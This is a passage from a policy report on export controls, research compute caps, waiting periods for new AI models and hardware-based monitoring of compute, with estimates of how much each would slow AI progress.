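The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, shows how slow enforcement can be. Huang testified that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that the company didn't want them to look inside some boxes. He said he had not believed that it was diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department didn't add Megaspeed to its blacklist, the Entity List, until 23 November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau, and that it held up the listing for months. If those reports are right, the problem was that the government was reluctant to act on its suspicions. Nvidia says it has since deployed software that helps locate its chips, but this won't help much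 unless someone follows up on the results.

### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese developer can also use chips in another country over the internet. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, can buy the servers and rent them to the developer, so that only data crosses the border. The developer can then copy the trained model to China. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

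The Commerce Department filed a rule against this practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on physical shipments. Exporters now need a licence to ship chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will serve a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

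"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 has about 15,800 of these units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as one unit are counted together. A Chinese company could rent several hundred H100s for research without triggering the rule. That is far more than many of Barnett's innovations needed, but too few to train a frontier model.

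The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. Data centres that already provided significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, or they may lose access to future exports.

Suppliers reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks paused loans for related projects, and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. This worked without the cooperation of Chinese developers because the sellers and lenders had too much to lose.

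The rule still has gaps because it depends on what an exporter knows, and a Chinese customer can conceal its identity by buying through an intermediary. Nanos and colleagues also point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

### Chips made in China

China can also make its own AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend line and chips from Cambricon, but its foundries lack the most advanced lithography machines. Even an article in the state-run *Global Times*, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), includes the telecom analyst Xiang Ligang's view that these machines remain a bottleneck. Developers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but this takes more electricity and equipment.

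Chinese chips are more competitive for inference than for frontier training. Tao quotes another analyst, Chen Jing, who thinks Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already do many inference tasks that companies had planned to run on Nvidia's H200. This matters for takeoff because developers also use inference to run AIs that do research.

China's largest foundry, SMIC, could process about 1.12 million wafers a month (counted as eight-inch discs) in September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier. Most of this growth may be in ordinary chips, so it gives little idea of how many AI chips China could make. Chinese designers have also used foreign foundries. The November rule makes that harder by narrowing the ways a foundry can show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer isn't a restricted AI chip.

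### Distillation from American models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer gets some of the benefit of the experiments and training that went into the stronger model, even if it lacks the chips to repeat them. Export controls can't prevent this, because only text reaches China.

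American companies and agencies have accused Chinese developers of relying on distillation. The columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (roughly, "After two quiet months, has Kimi K3.1 Pro restored Chinese models' honour?"), disputes that distillation explains their success. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, attributes Kimi K3's jump in quality to new architecture. Its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, improved again in October 2026, after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation.

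This is decent evidence that Moonshot doesn't depend entirely on copying, but it doesn't show that distillation is unimportant. The defences may not have blocked all distillation, and Moonshot could have used outputs from before they were in place. 佘 also argues that distillation can help a developer catch up but not take the lead. If so, a developer that relies on it will slow down when the developers ahead of it do.

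### The gap between open and closed models

If the controls work, Chinese models should be further behind American ones than they would otherwise have been. The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, which means that anyone can download them, while the best American models are closed. Researchers usually measure how long ago a closed model first matched the best open-weight one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and Epoch AI uses its own Capabilities Index. Two studies cover skill in cybersecurity: one by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI, and the other by the UK's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

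| Measured by | Skills | Period | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Late 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

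These lags are short considering how much less compute China has. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Under the earlier formula for a cut in compute, with a = 0.5 and b = 1, a developer with a seventh of its rival's compute takes about four times as long to make the same progress. If the two had started level in October 2022, the one with less compute would now be about three years behind.

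The formula assumes that each developer makes its own discoveries, but a follower can read papers, hire experienced people, distil other developers' models, and avoid approaches that failed elsewhere. The imbalance also built up gradually, and it is between countries, not companies. So the measured gap is a poor guide to how a restriction would affect the leading developers, who have nobody to copy.

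The gap also does not show by itself what the controls did, because nobody can observe how far behind Chinese models would have been without them. Chinese models could lag by three months whether the controls achieved nothing or prevented China from taking the lead.

Models can lag for reasons other than a lack of chips. Export controls don't stop Amazon from buying chips, but Raschka found that its Ergo, the best American open-weight model on 3 December, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

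The measured lag also depends on the test and the date. Raschka's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it grew to 93 only because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the model scored 55 on another index from Artificial Analysis at its launch in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. But a commenter on *How far behind are open models* recalls a METR test from November 2025 that put Kimi K2 level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about nine months old by then. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using a single set of benchmarks over several years, because each benchmark reflects what mattered when it was made. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

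A comparison of the best models also omits how many copies each side can run. Two developers might have equally good models while one has seven times as many chips. Once AI systems do much of the research, the developer with more chips can run more of them and should pull ahead. The controls could therefore have a larger effect during takeoff than benchmarks show beforehand.

### What the controls achieved

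The strongest evidence that the controls have slowed Chinese developers is how hard Chinese companies work to get round them. They wouldn't pay smugglers or rent servers abroad if Chinese chips were just as good and plentiful. Xiang told Tao that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", and pointed to the cost of building large training clusters. Tao also cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could together widen the gap through 2027.

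Huang and others in the industry argue that tighter controls speed up China's own chip industry and waste a chance to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. This argument has some merit. When Nvidia's shipments of H200s and similar chips to China stopped, companies there had to reconsider their plans, and the analyst Ma Jihua expects a long halt to speed up the move to domestic chips. A guaranteed market gives Huawei and its suppliers money and experience. But Rhodium Group describes Beijing as already trying to do without American chips to become self-reliant. Under looser controls, Chinese companies might have bought more from Nvidia while their government built up the domestic industry anyway.

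The table shows Rhodium Group's estimates of how many times more compute would be in the United States than would be available to Chinese companies. In the transactional scenario, the US government lets Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the US government enforces the rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

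| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If the American total is the same in both scenarios, strict enforcement leaves Chinese companies with about 40% less compute in 2027. By the same formula, that would slow a Chinese developer by a further factor of about 1.5, provided it couldn't make up the difference by copying.

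The results for 2030 depend on whether strict controls make Chinese production grow faster. If production would grow at the same rate under either policy, strict enforcement gives the United States a larger advantage, whether that rate is fast or slow. But if production would grow slowly under looser controls and quickly under strict ones, the ratio in 2030 is 5 under both policies, and strict enforcement no longer gives any extra advantage. A government that expects takeoff before 2030 has good reason to accept that risk, because strict enforcement gives the United States a much larger advantage in 2027. If takeoff comes later, China may by then have a chip supply that American controls can't reach.

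## Caps on research computing and waiting periods for new models

Export controls do nothing to slow the companies that already own most of the world's AI chips. Slowing them requires limits on how they use those chips. A government could cap the size of their training runs, cap the share of compute that goes to research, or require a waiting period before each new model is used to build the next one. A company could also postpone a training run voluntarily, as Anthropic did in November 2026. People in the field call this pacing, which means deliberately delaying AI with a given capability without necessarily halting development.

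### Training caps

A training cap is a legal limit on the FLOP that a company can use to train one model. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a company can train any number of models as long as each stays within that limit. It can also run experiments, sell its existing models and use them for research. Barnett considers a monthly budget of operations instead, which would at least stop a company from making up for the cap with many small runs.

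Companies can also improve a model in ways that a limit on training barely affects. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives several examples. Reasoning training, a late stage of training on multi-step problems, often adds more capability for the same compute than other late-stage methods. Distillation uses compute outside the main training run. A finished model can also do much more with a coding environment or web access, which may require no further training.

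A company could get around a cap on research computing by having its largest existing model write millions of worked solutions, recording that work as inference, and training a smaller model on the solutions. A careful regulator would count the compute used to write them. But the regulator would then have to distinguish the solutions from ordinary answers to customers, and the company could train on those answers too.

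### How better methods erode a cap

Under a fixed FLOP cap, the best model that a company may legally train still gets better every year as methods improve. The usual estimate, from models released between 2012 and 2023, is that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would achieve what takes 27 times as much compute, 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, today. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates a threefold yearly gain, based on the falling prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware.

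Newer models suggest a much faster rate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers models released from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that set a new low for the training compute needed to reach that level. A weighted average of the slopes gives a sixtyfold gain in training efficiency per year, and the median gives sixteenfold. At the sixtyfold rate, efficiency would rise 216,000-fold in three years, and a 10^24 FLOP run could then do what takes 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP today. By Barnett's figures, 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP is at least two thousand times what frontier training used in 2025.

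| Yearly gain | What a 10^24 FLOP run equals after three years | Years until it equals today's 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.4 × 10^24 | 11.4 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| 20-fold | 8 × 10^27 | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | 2.2 × 10^29 | 1.1 |

The sixtyfold estimate came with a forecast of about twentyfold for the following year, and an 80% chance that the figure would fall between twofold and two-hundredfold. Across that range, it would take between ten months and six and a half years before a 10^24 FLOP run could equal today's 10^26. The sixtyfold figure also measures how quickly developers reproduce abilities that some model already has, and they may be able to learn from that model's outputs. If a cap applied to everyone, nobody would be training larger models for the others to copy.

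A cap might erode more slowly than the threefold estimate implies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models without particular innovations and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Including other innovations from the literature, they estimate that better methods reduced the compute needed at small scale by a factor of less than 100 between 2012 and 2023. The usual estimate for the same years is a factor of 22,000.

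They attribute most of the difference to methods that help more as training runs get larger. The LSTM, an older design, needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. As Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* notes, past gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown, and a cap stops that growth. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year, which matches the top row of the table. But the experiments used tiny models, and the estimates leave out reasoning training, which became important later.

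Algorithmic progress would probably speed up during takeoff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that AI may automate this kind of research relatively early. If AI doubled the pace, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would become ninefold, and after three years a 10^24 FLOP training run would match one that had needed 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

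To keep the best legal model at the same level, a regulator would therefore have to lower the cap every year, to a third of its previous value if the gain is threefold. Nobody can fix that schedule in advance, because progress is uneven. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models trained with similar amounts of compute and finds that the yearly gain in ability differs sixteenfold from one level of compute to another.

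### Research compute caps

A research compute cap limits the share of its compute that a company may use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap of 15% from January 2027. The cap would cover experiments on algorithms and data, the production of training data, the training of more capable models, and any AI systems that help with these. In the paper's illustration, a company starts with 64% of its compute on such work and 19% on serving customers, so the cap would make it move about half its chips to other uses. Larsen and Dean work at the AI Futures Project, which has published most of the detailed proposals and forecasts on pacing.

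The company could still train a frontier model within the 15%, though that would leave less for experiments. It could use its other chips to serve more customers or do more safety research. Because small experiments also count toward the cap, it restrains the search for new methods far more than a training cap does.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes minimum shares of compute instead, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. A minimum of 100% for customers would amount to a pause, which the group thinks the US government could order with very little preparation. During a pause, staff could still make existing models cheaper to run, and a company that expected the pause could produce training data in advance.

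The easiest way for a company to comply only on paper is to label capabilities research as safety research. Much research makes models both safer and more capable, and the company knows far more about its work than the regulator does. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results from their safety compute. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay for the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. The group therefore suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough that misusing all of it would do little harm.

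A company could also move the work elsewhere, by paying another firm to produce training data on that firm's own chips or by training on its customers' conversations. The longer version of the proposal, also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), lists outside compute and misclassified research among the most worrying loopholes, because a company can drift into either without explicitly deceiving anyone.

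Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the phase in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. The earlier formula for a cut in compute gives a similar result. Going from 64% to 15% is a 4.3-fold cut, which makes the same progress take about three times as long. An explosion that was six months away would then be eighteen months away, a delay of one year. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* gives an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 for the slowdown from a tenfold cut. For this smaller cut, the range is about 2.2 to 3.7, or a delay of seven to sixteen months.

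The estimate of a year therefore assumes, in effect, that the explosion is close. If it were two years away, the same cap would add about four years, provided it stayed in force. A government that introduced the cap late would gain less time than forecast. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable.

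A cap on research's share of a company's computing also lets research computing grow in absolute terms. If the company's chips multiply 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock, then after fifteen months 15% of them equals 64% of all the chips it had at the start. The company still has less than a quarter of the research compute it would have had without the cap.

How much the delay is worth depends partly on what happens to the freed chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between customers, safety research and making AI more capable. If developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of leading to catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers that chance to 51% in Gan's main scenario, without delaying any new capability. A 25% chance falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also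 slowed capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

This is a fair challenge to the idea that slowing down matters most. But the percentages depend on Gan's assumptions about how quickly compute produces safety knowledge, and on a limit on how much service customers may lose. A delay also gives time for things that compute can't do, such as passing a law.

### Waiting periods

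A waiting period limits which models a company may use for research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement among five principles for legislation. For an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, a company would not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the passage in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

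The company can still sell the new model, test it and use it for safety work, but its researchers keep using the older models. The public may therefore get a model before the company's own research staff do, which would give outsiders some time to react. The AI Futures Project's August proposal is much stricter, with a minimum age of perhaps nine months for any model that helps with AI research.

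The word "significantly" would let a company release many small improvements, none significant by itself, and use each one immediately. The company could also let a partner do AI research with the new model and then buy the findings. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could do the forbidden research on unmonitored chips, so a waiting period also needs audits of compute.

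*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives forecasts for the waiting periods and for Anthropic's postponed training run. The table shows these forecasts alongside Larsen and Dean's estimate for the cap.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 15% research compute cap from January 2027 | about a year (to the intelligence explosion) | not given |
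| Waiting period of 60–90 days from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| Pretraining postponed by six weeks | 2–3 days (to dangerous capabilities) | not given |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. The forecast for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days also generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement, which would close the gap left by the word "significantly". The forecasts all come from a group that campaigns for pacing, and nobody has been able to check its model against a real slowdown.

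A waiting period of 60 to 90 days delays automated research by only about two months in total, even though it applies to several models in a row, because the company keeps working with its old model while it waits and loses only the extra help the new one would have given. Suppose AI's help doubles the speed of research every year. A 75-day wait then makes research about 13% slower. If the speed doubles every two months, research is 57% slower. For a 14-day wait, the figures are 3% and 15%.

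### Anthropic's fourteen days

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), Anthropic may lengthen the period later.

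Häggström finds the offer so inadequate that it makes him "very nearly" speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI, and that no progress happens during each wait. Even then, the waits add up to 84 days. He also objects that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days but won't adopt that unless competitors do. In Häggström's view, a company that might destroy the world should take any chance of delay unconditionally, and preferably stop.

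Häggström's calculation is generous to Anthropic, since work continues during the waits. Lifland expects an even shorter delay, with a median of two to four weeks depending on the milestone, but calls this "non-negligible" and welcomes it as practice. That practice would include deciding which tasks count as capabilities research, switching the coding tools back to an older model, and finding out how much the work slows down. If a law later required a 90-day wait, regulators could copy whatever had worked.

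That is a good reason to try 14 days, but a weak reason for keeping that length. A trial in one willing company also can't show how a company would behave if it resented the rule and tried to evade it.

### The postponed training run

Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that the delay wasn't a response to any incident and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees moved from frontier development to safety-related work. Amodei said that the delay had helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

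While a training run is postponed, the company can still run experiments, improve its existing models and use them for research. The run then benefits from what the researchers learned in the meantime, so a model that begins training in January should be better than one that began in November. In Lifland's model, a six-week postponement therefore causes a delay of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

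Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since six weeks can erase a good part of a company's lead over competitors and still hardly delay the arrival of dangerous AI. A postponement is also easy to fake, because outsiders can't tell whether the training run would otherwise have started on time. The security repairs may well have been more useful than the delay.

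### When in takeoff the delay falls

Research compute caps and waiting periods slow different parts of takeoff. In an invented example, takeoff has three stages that require equal amounts of research. The AI researchers improve between stages, so the first stage takes twelve months, the second four and the third one. A compute cap makes every stage take three times as long. A three-month waiting period makes the company use the previous stage's AI researchers for the first three months of the second and third stages.

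| Stage | No rule | Research compute cap | Three-month waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 36 months | 12 months |
| Second | 4 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Third | 1 month | 3 months | 3.25 months |

The cap adds 34 months in all, but only two fall in the last stage, when the systems are most dangerous and most useful to study. The waiting period adds a little over four months, more than half of them in the last stage. The real difference may be smaller, because a cut in compute should slow research more once AI systems do most of it. But the AI Futures Project's simulations show the same pattern, and the group considers it a weakness of caps that most of the delay they cause comes at low levels of capability.

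A waiting period also slows a company more when takeoff is faster, whereas a cap slows the company at any takeoff speed. If AI turns out to improve research only slowly, a waiting period has very little effect on the company, so even people who doubt that takeoff will be fast have little reason to oppose it.

The choice between capping research compute and requiring waiting periods depends partly on what is driving progress now. METR credited AI with about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done with AI will also give them more compute to test their ideas. Allowing for that brings AI's share below 50%, which favours caps on research compute. Tadepalli infers Anthropic's extra compute from its incentives, so the company's actual figures could overturn the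 argument.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and a combination of the two as best. The post also describes a variant called a freeze that bars all models above a fixed capability level from AI research, however old they are. A freeze could slow the end of takeoff far more than a waiting period, which lets those models be used once they are old enough.

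A Californian bill, SB 27, would impose both a cap and a waiting period from 1 April 2027. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 8 December 2026, with the cap's percentage and the length of the waiting period in days still blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27*. They think it could gain a year or so, though they call that estimate quite optimistic.

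Their main worry is that the bill exempts models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Methods have improved so much that a new model below this threshold can probably already beat larger models old enough to have cleared a waiting period of several months. A company could then do its research with small new models, and the waiting period would hardly affect it. If small models were exempt from the research cap too, the bill would achieve even less. So improving methods, which would take years to undermine a training cap, might undermine this bill before it takes effect.

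The start date is another problem. One member of the group gives May 2027 as the median date for full automation of AI research, a month after the rules would start, and the others give median dates later that year.

### When lifting a restriction causes a rush

A common objection to all of these rules is that they create an overhang, which leads to a rush when they end. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two necessary conditions for such a rush. The restriction has to end suddenly, or someone has to evade it. Developers also have to be able to catch up with where they would have been, instead of resuming at their old pace from where they stopped.

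A training cap comes closest to meeting both conditions. If the largest runs would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, a company that kept buying chips during a two-year cap could try a run 25 times larger when it ends. The company still probably wouldn't catch up completely, because it would have no practice with runs of intermediate size and would have missed the revenue, data and research help that intermediate models would have brought. Storage prices never returned to their old trend after the Thai floods, which also suggests that lost progress doesn't always come back.

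Under a cap on research compute, the chips kept out of research serve customers, but a company could move many of them back to research soon after the cap ended. Suppose a cap delays the start of takeoff by a year and then lapses. If the company has 3.3 times as many chips by then, the formula for compute implies that it will go through takeoff about 2.4 times as fast. A twelve-month takeoff would shrink to five months, so the year's delay would postpone the end of takeoff by only five months. This is a serious objection to lifting the cap just before takeoff, but the extra chips can't speed up takeoff while the cap stays in force.

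Ending a waiting period causes a smaller jump, because the company immediately gets models that are newer than the ones it was using by at most the length of the wait. This would usually make little difference after a 14-day wait, but it could be a very large step after a nine-month wait in the middle of a fast takeoff.

Lifting a restriction gradually could reduce the rush when it ends. For example, a regulator could raise a research cap from 15% to 20% and then 25%, with time to study the new models after each increase. A fixed training cap already has a somewhat similar effect, because companies use new methods as they find them. This weakens the cap over time, but it also leaves fewer unused methods when the cap ends. Limiting chip production as well would reduce the number of chips available for a rush.

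But a gradual schedule helps only if the government keeps to it. AI Impacts says a restriction could end suddenly if, for example, a law expires, a court strikes it down, or a rival's breakthrough frightens a government into dropping it. The risk grows the longer the restriction lasts. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could keep a large amount of compute out of capability research. It calls this compute "dry tinder", which might allow a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

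## How governments can monitor AI development

A research cap or a waiting period slows a company only if outsiders can tell whether it complies, and governments mostly can't check this yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that regulators in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on companies to report their own compute use. For example, the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but nobody independently measures how much compute was used.

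### What a monitor has to establish

Suppose a law limits capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute. The company reports that it owns a million chips and uses 150,000 of them for such research. A monitor has to establish where the million chips are, what they are used for, and whether the company has left any chips or work out of its report. Hidden research matters more under a tighter cap. If the company secretly uses another 5% of its compute for capabilities research, the total compute for that research rises by a third under a 15% cap but doubles under a 5% cap.

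Compute is easier to check than data or ideas, which people can copy with little trace, because somebody has to make, sell, house and power every chip. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* adds that compute tends to rise with capability and that developers can measure it early. The UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) includes the amount of compute, its location and its split between training and inference in its list of what outsiders could verify now or soon.

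Proof that certain chips do only inference, an example from *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, would help enforce a cap on training but do little to enforce a cap on research, because AI systems that do research also run on inference.

### Where the chips are

A chip registry gives every advanced chip an identity number and records its owner and location from manufacture to disposal. Regulators could build one from manufacturers' sales records. Fewer than two dozen factories made reasonably advanced chips in 2023, so registering new chips is manageable. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological hurdle to tracking shipments. A registry misses chips sold before it began, unless their owners declare them, and it goes out of date when someone resells a chip without reporting it.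 It also doesn't record what a chip is used for.

Location checks can test whether the registry is right. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within four milliseconds is at most 600 km away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in Shanghai couldn't answer a server in Singapore that quickly. Slow networks can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years.

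Ansari thinks location tracking through software needs only engineering work, and Nvidia has already deployed software that helps locate its chips. Barnett and colleagues give location tracking through secure hardware their lowest readiness rating, meaning that no working prototype exists. Ansari also thinks a tamper-resistant version needs more research, so the two views are compatible. An owner who extracted a chip's secret key could respond to location checks from somewhere else, and a chip with no network connection can't respond at all. But if a registered chip stops responding, inspectors have a reason to visit.

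Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and compare their serial numbers with the registry. Ansari considers this possible now, as do Barnett and colleagues. But inspections take a lot of labour and show only what is there on the day. Monitoring electricity use can partly cover the time between visits. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a site that declares 50,000 chips should draw about 75 megawatts. If it draws 100 megawatts, it might hold almost 17,000 undeclared chips.

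Inspectors also need to know which sites to visit. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, but inspectors can't tell from heat or electricity use whether a site is running AI or other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. Barnett and colleagues suggest concentrating AI chips in a few declared data centres, which would make a large undeclared site suspicious in itself.

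### What the chips are doing

To bill customers, cloud companies already record how many chips each one uses, for how long and with how much network traffic. Software can use similar data to guess what kind of work the chips are doing. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but on data from users who weren't trying to hide anything. Even that accuracy could produce many false alarms. If one job in a hundred is a training run, and the classifier is right about 95% of training runs and 95% of other jobs, about five out of six alarms are false.

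A customer can also split the work among several cloud companies. Ansari cites a calculation for the language model BLOOM, whose training took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Its developers could in theory have presented this as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. To detect this, the cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities and share the records with each other or a regulator.

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. A tap placed between servers could help inspectors distinguish training from inference. In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model, so the traffic between them is heavy and regular. Inference usually needs less communication between large groups of chips. A tap could also save samples of the traffic, so that inspectors could repeat some of the calculations on a trusted computer and check whether the results match.

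Network taps can't detect work that stays inside one server, and encryption can make the traffic unreadable. Some training methods also require much less communication between computers. In the INTELLECT-1 training run, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Data centres already use ordinary taps for security and troubleshooting, but taps that can verify AI work without exposing a company's secrets still need development.

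The most direct tool would be a meter on the chip that counts its operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's own software. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, secure meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, years after Lifland and colleagues' median dates for fully automated AI research, which are in 2027.

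### Which hardware tools are ready

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms. Some appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready before a secure one. The table lists the main entries.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Monitoring and verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, classifying cooperative users' work, power monitoring, trade data, inspections | Export controls, refusing cloud customers, reporting rules for large training runs |
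| Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registries, software location checks, identity checks on cloud customers | Limits on the size of clusters, wider controls on chip production |
| Needs research and development | Meters on chips, proofs of how a developer trained a model, sealed monitoring processors | Off-switches in chips, licences that the hardware enforces |
| Speculative | Training that starts only after several parties approve it cryptographically | Limits on networking built into chips |

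The tools usable today can find chips and estimate how much computation they do, but tools that could prove what the chips were computing to someone who distrusts their owner are mostly years away. For example, the H100 chip has a secure area that can certify what software is running, but in the systems Ansari reviewed, this worked for only one chip at a time, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

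Proofs of training are also unfinished. In one design, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model during training. An inspector then picks two consecutive copies and repeats the training between them to check that the first leads to the second. If there are 1,000 such intervals, repeating ten takes about 1% of the original run's computation. This could confirm that a declared run happened as described, but it wouldn't uncover a run that the developer never declared.

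Monitoring hardware can work without being tamper-proof. Ansari argues that to deter companies, it only has to make cheating cost more than complying. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one is impractical, and inspectors might find the damage. A more serious danger is that a state plants a weakness in the design or at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run.

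### Compute disclosures step by step

Without waiting for new chips, a regulator can ask a company how it uses the ones it already has. Larsen and Dean propose verified compute allocation disclosures, in which a company regularly reports how it is using its chips and an independent auditor checks the report.

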